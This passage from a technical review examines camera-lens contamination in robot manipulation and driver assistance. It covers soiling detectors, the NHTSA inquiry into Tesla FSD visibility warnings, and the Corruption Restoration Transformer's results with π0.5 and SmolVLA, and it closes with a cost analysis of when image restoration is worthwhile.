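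### Newer detectors and problems in the data

Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, classify every pixel instead of every tile. The best of their nine networks reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet. They caution that the figures are not directly comparable, because they had only the 5,000 public images from the WoodScape driving dataset, while the older network used a much larger private collection.

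The outputs also differ. Beránek and colleagues describe the older tiles as 4 × 4 pixels, but Das and colleagues divided each image into 4 × 4 tiles, so a tile in a 1280 × 800 pixel image would measure 320 × 200 pixels. The pixel-level result is useful mainly because it locates dirt far more precisely, which matters when checking whether a stain covers the gripper's fingertips.

Their check of the public WoodScape dataset may be more important than the new score. Its images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the published split puts frames from the same run in both the training and the test set. They made a new split that keeps each run together. They also found 685 images with plainly wrong labels, 519 with ambiguous ones and about 1,375 with inconsistent ones. Together these make up about half the dataset if the groups don't overlap. Leaving out the images with wrong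 or ambiguous labels shortened training and made little difference to accuracy.

Other work tries to reduce the effect of dirt by adding sensors. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) notes that the earlier soiling studies looked only at camera images, not at systems that merge several sensors into a view of the road from above.

### Warnings that come too late

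Accuracy on single images does not measure how quickly a detector responds. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining response speed in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. The system's software is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents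 that may be related.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the handover to the driver. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise. The agency has raised concerns but has not reached a final finding in these documents. The inquiry is about glare, fog and airborne dust, not dirt on the lens, but these timings would be just as useful for testing a robot arm. For example, if an arm is one second from closing its gripper, a detector that waits for two seconds of consistent evidence will not prevent a bad grasp.

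### Choosing a response

SoilingNet lists three uses for a detector's output: starting a cleaning system, reducing trust in the affected part of the image, and choosing a suitable restoration method. A robot arm can also slow down, or carry on if the dirt is harmless.

| Response | Suitable when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The dirt is thin or far from the hand and target | The target may move behind the dirt later |
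| Ignore a region | The policy has trained with masked images | An untrained policy may react badly to the mask |
| Ignore a camera | Another view shows the target, and the policy can work without the dirty one | Many policies depend on the wrist view |
| Restore the image | Some light from the scene still gets through | Delay, and possibly invented detail |
| Slow down | The contamination is moving or flickering | A fixed error remains |
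| Stop for cleaning | Dirt hides the fingertips or target | Lost time, and some tasks can't stop safely midway |

Uřičář and colleagues explain that many older vision programs process each part of an image separately, so engineers can switch them off where the lens is dirty. This is harder with neural networks because they combine information from the whole image, and a stain in one corner can affect the output for another. Painting the stain black doesn't solve this unless the policy has learned to handle black patches.

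Slowing down gives the robot more images per centimetre of movement. As in the gripper model, the extra images average out errors that change from one image to the next, but not the fixed error from a persistent stain. Slower movement may reduce the damage from a collision, but the robot needs a better view for the grasp.

A robot can stop to check its camera most easily before an episode begins, when it isn't in the middle of a task such as pouring water. It could point its wrist camera at a printed card from the same position each time and compare the picture with a clean reference. This would reveal existing smudges, but the robot would still have to detect splashes during the task, while its arm is moving.

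### The Corruption Restoration Transformer

The Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT) repairs each camera image before the policy receives it, so the policy doesn't need retraining. CRT divides the image into overlapping patches, compares them with one another and outputs a complete new image. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues tested it with π0.5 and SmolVLA.

Training CRT required pairs of clean and corrupted pictures of exactly the same scene. The researchers ran the policies in simulation with clean images and kept one successful episode for each of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks and 50 Meta-World tasks. Software then added corruptions to the recorded frames. This gave 27,310 pairs from LIBERO and 21,350 from Meta-World, or 48,660 in total. They used 80% for training and 20% for validation. Each benchmark has its own version of CRT.

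The five corruptions are a black square in the centre, strong Gaussian noise, black horizontal lines over 20% or 50% of the image, and "water drops", which are blurred, semi-transparent circles in random places. Only the drops and perhaps the square resemble dirt on a lens.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L = 10 · L₁ + 1 · L_SSIM + 0.05 · L_adv

- L₁ is the average absolute difference between the restored image G(x′) and the clean image x.
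- L_SSIM is 1 − SSIM(x, G(x′)), where SSIM is a score for how well brightness, contrast and structure match.
- L_adv comes from a second network, the discriminator D, which learns to tell real clean images from restored ones. The discriminator tries to maximise log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(x′))), averaged over the images, and CRT learns to make its restorations pass as real.

The first two terms reward accuracy, and the third rewards realistic images because restorers trained only on pixel differences tend to produce blurry results. The third term's small weight keeps the output close to the true image during training.

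CRT takes 10 to 50 milliseconds and uses about 1 GB of graphics memory. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues call the delay negligible because the policies need hundreds of milliseconds. That is reasonable for stationary objects, but if an object is moving at 10 cm per second, the delay adds 1 to 5 mm of error unless the policy compensates for it.

The table gives success rates in percent, without and with CRT.

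| Images | π0.5, LIBERO-Long | SmolVLA, LIBERO-Long | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 | 58 → 47 |
| Black square | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 | 33 → 40.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 | 27.6 → 34.6 |
| Lines, 50% | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 | 20.6 → 32.2 |
| Lines, 20% | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 | 20 → 41.4 |
| Water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 | 40 → 43.3 |

For π0.5, CRT removed most of the harm from water drops and nearly all of the harm from lines. Under noise, success fell from 87% to 79% with CRT, although the paper's text lists this result among the recoveries. The whole-number percentages suggest about 100 episodes per setting. If so, the 8-point fall has a standard error of about 5 points and could be chance, but the 19-point gain under water drops is too large to be chance.

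SmolVLA benefited much less. On LIBERO-Long, CRT raised its average over the five corruptions only from 8.2% to 9.6% and lowered its score on clean images by 10 points. On Meta-World, the average rose from 28% to 38%, but the score on clean images fell 11 points. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest that smaller policies are more sensitive to the slight changes CRT makes to every image.

All these tests used the corruption types and benchmarks that CRT was trained on, so the network had already learned to remove these lines and circles from these kitchens and tables. The results show that a restorer can repair familiar faults in familiar scenes, which could be enough for a robot at one fixed workstation. They give little indication of how well CRT would handle a new type of contamination, such as a coffee stain, in a new kitchen.

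### What restoration cannot recover

The thin-layer equation gives a simple test of whether a picture still contains the hidden detail. If the software knows the dirt maps a and b and the surrounding light c, it can solve for the clean image:

I₀ = (I − c · b) / a

Where half the light gets through (a = 0.5), this doubles both the scene's contrast and the camera's noise. At a = 0.02, it multiplies both by 50, so noise of one brightness level becomes 50 levels. At a = 0, the equation can't be solved for the scene, because the recorded pixel is the same whatever lies behind the dirt. Li and Cao's restoration method likewise treats partly blocked areas as a deblurring problem and fully blocked ones as inpainting, which means filling a gap with something that fits its surroundings.

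Suppose thick mud on the camera hides a mug's handle, which points left in half of all cases and right in the other half. Both arrangements produce the same camera image, so a restorer that receives only that image must give the same output for both. If training rewards only a small average error, the output may be a faint smear on both sides. Training with a discriminator would penalize the smear and push the network towards one sharp, realistic handle that is on the wrong side half the time. The policy then receives a clean-looking picture with no indication that the handle's position is a guess.

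CRT's result with the black square seems to contradict this, since π0.5 recovered from 65% to 89% with the centre of the image completely hidden. But LIBERO's objects start in familiar places and CRT was trained on the same ten tasks, so the content it filled in would often be correct. Part of the gain may also come from removing a strange black patch. Moving the hidden object to a new position would distinguish these explanations. If CRT still drew the object in its old place, restoration could hurt performance more than the square did.

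### Borrowing pixels from other frames

A part of the scene that is hidden in one frame may be visible in another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Let's See Clearly*, use this to clean videos from moving cameras. To restore a frame, their software:

1. estimates how each part of the picture moves between that frame and a neighbouring one;
2. finds the dirt, which stands out because it doesn't move with the scene;
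3. estimates how the background behind the dirt must be moving;
4. shifts the neighbouring frame to line up with the current one;
5. copies pixels that are dirty in the current frame but clean in the neighbouring one;
6. repeats this with more frames, and fills in whatever is still hidden with a guess.

A second stage then makes the restored frames consistent with one another.

In a test on 30 artificially dirtied clips, the first stage reached a PSNR of 35.37 decibels, compared with 35.05 for the best single-image method. The small gap suggests that borrowing pixels added little accuracy in this test, probably because most of the dirt was semi-transparent. When Li and colleagues removed the last step, which fills in remaining gaps, the PSNR fell to 29.61. The full system scored slightly lower than its first stage, at 34.98, but its output flickered less from frame to frame.

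The software is too slow to use directly in robot control, taking 1.36 seconds to produce one 384 × 384 image on a 2080 Ti graphics card. It also uses both earlier and later frames. A robot that has to act immediately cannot wait for later frames, so a version for robots would have to rely on past ones.

Software can recover a hidden object from several frames if the camera moves enough to uncover it, the object stays still or moves predictably, and the software can line up the views. With the camera from the earlier example, the 3 mm spot of mud dims an area about 5 cm wide at a distance of 30 cm. Moving the camera 5 cm sideways would therefore bring everything in that area into clear view, and the software could store an image of it.

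These conditions often fail during a grasp. When a wrist camera moves straight towards a mug, the middle of the picture hardly shifts, so mud there keeps hiding the same spot. Once the gripper holds the mug, the mug moves with the camera and stays behind the mud. A remembered view also becomes wrong if someone moves the mug, and a wrong view could be worse than none, as in LIBERO-VPro's stale-image tests of π0.5.

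### Better-looking images, similar segmentation

CLP, the dataset of photographs taken through real contaminated glass, can be used to test whether restoring an image helps the program that uses it next. Park and colleagues trained four restoration networks on it. The best, DiffUIR, reached about 31 to 32 decibels with water droplets, 27 to 29 with condensation and 24 to 25 with mud. They then gave restored images to two segmentation networks. The table shows mean intersection over union, with the percentage of correctly labelled pixels in brackets.

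| Segmentation network | No restoration | DiffUIR | NAFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former | 33.4 (66.8) | 33.6 (68.3) | 33.5 (66.9) |
| DINOv2 | 45.4 (78.6) | 45.4 (74.2) | 43.6 (74.2) |

Restoration barely helped Mask2Former and lowered DINOv2's pixel accuracy by more than four points, even when the other score stayed the same. Both segmentation networks had trained on contaminated images, so they may have learned to use whatever was visible through the dirt, and restoration could have removed or altered some of it. A network trained only on clean images might gain more from restoration.

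The dataset also includes a test on unfamiliar dirt, which CRT lacks. Park and colleagues compared restoration networks trained on SIDL, an earlier collection of photographs from smartphones with dirty lenses, with the same networks trained on CLP. On CLP's test images, the networks trained on SIDL scored 2.1 to 2.8 decibels lower for condensation and water, and 4.9 and 6.9 decibels lower for mud. A loss of 6.9 decibels makes the typical brightness error about 2.2 times as large. Both datasets contain real dirt photographed with phones, so switching from simulated circles to a real robot's lens could cause a larger drop.

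### When to switch restoration on

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest running CRT only when software detects a corruption, but they did not test this. Their results make it possible to estimate when it would be worthwhile. Let G be the gain in success rate from restoring a corrupted image and C the loss from restoring a clean one. If the image has a probability q of being corrupted, restoration helps on average when

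q · G > (1 − q) · C, or q > C / (C + G)

For π0.5 with water drops, restoration gains 19 points when drops are present and loses 1 point when the image is clean, so it is worthwhile if the chance of drops is above 5%. For SmolVLA on Meta-World, the gain is 3.3 points and the loss is 11, so the chance has to be above 77%. Under Gaussian noise, restoration makes π0.5 perform worse even when the noise is present, so it is not worthwhile at any probability.

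Now suppose that water drops affect one episode in ten, and a detector catches 99% of these and raises a false alarm in 9% of clean episodes. These rates are close to those of the tile detector for cars, although no one has measured them for a robot arm. After an alarm, the chance that the lens is really wet is

q = 0.1 · 0.99 / (0.1 · 0.99 + 0.9 · 0.09) = 55%

That is far above the threshold for π0.5 but below the one for SmolVLA. The table gives the expected success rates in percent.

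| Policy | Never restore | Always restore | Restore after an alarm | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 87.8 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| SmolVLA, Meta-World | 56.2 | 46.6 | 55.6 | 56.5 |

A better detector would hardly help π0.5, because false alarms do it so little harm. SmolVLA would do best without restoration unless the false-alarm rate fell below about 3%, and even a perfect detector would add only 0.3 points. Reducing the damage that CRT does to clean images would help SmolVLA more. One way to do this would be to replace only the pixels that the detector marks as dirty.

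The detector also has to identify the type of corruption, since the same restorer helped π0.5 when images had drops and may have hurt it when they had noise. It should distinguish thin dirt from opaque dirt, because only thin dirt leaves some of the scene visible for a restorer to work from. Das and colleagues' network labelled about 11% of opaque tiles as transparent or semi-transparent. In those tiles, a restorer would fill in the missing part of the scene with made-up content.

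If restoration often turns on and off between predictions, the policy receives slightly different versions of the scene, and its commands may jump. To prevent this, the robot could wait for a few contamination alarms in a row before turning restoration on, and for a longer run of clean images before turning it off. Waiting delays restoration, so the robot should require fewer alarms when the gripper is close to an object.

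Cleaning the lens is still better than restoring the image if the robot has many episodes ahead. With water drops, π0.5 succeeds 87% of the time with CRT and 90% with a clean lens and no CRT. If each failure wastes two minutes, the three-point difference wastes an average of 3.6 seconds per episode, so a one-minute wipe saves more time than it takes after about 17 episodes. Without restoration, the difference is 22 points and the wipe saves time after three episodes. If a failure could break something or hurt someone, it makes sense to stop and wipe the lens straight away.
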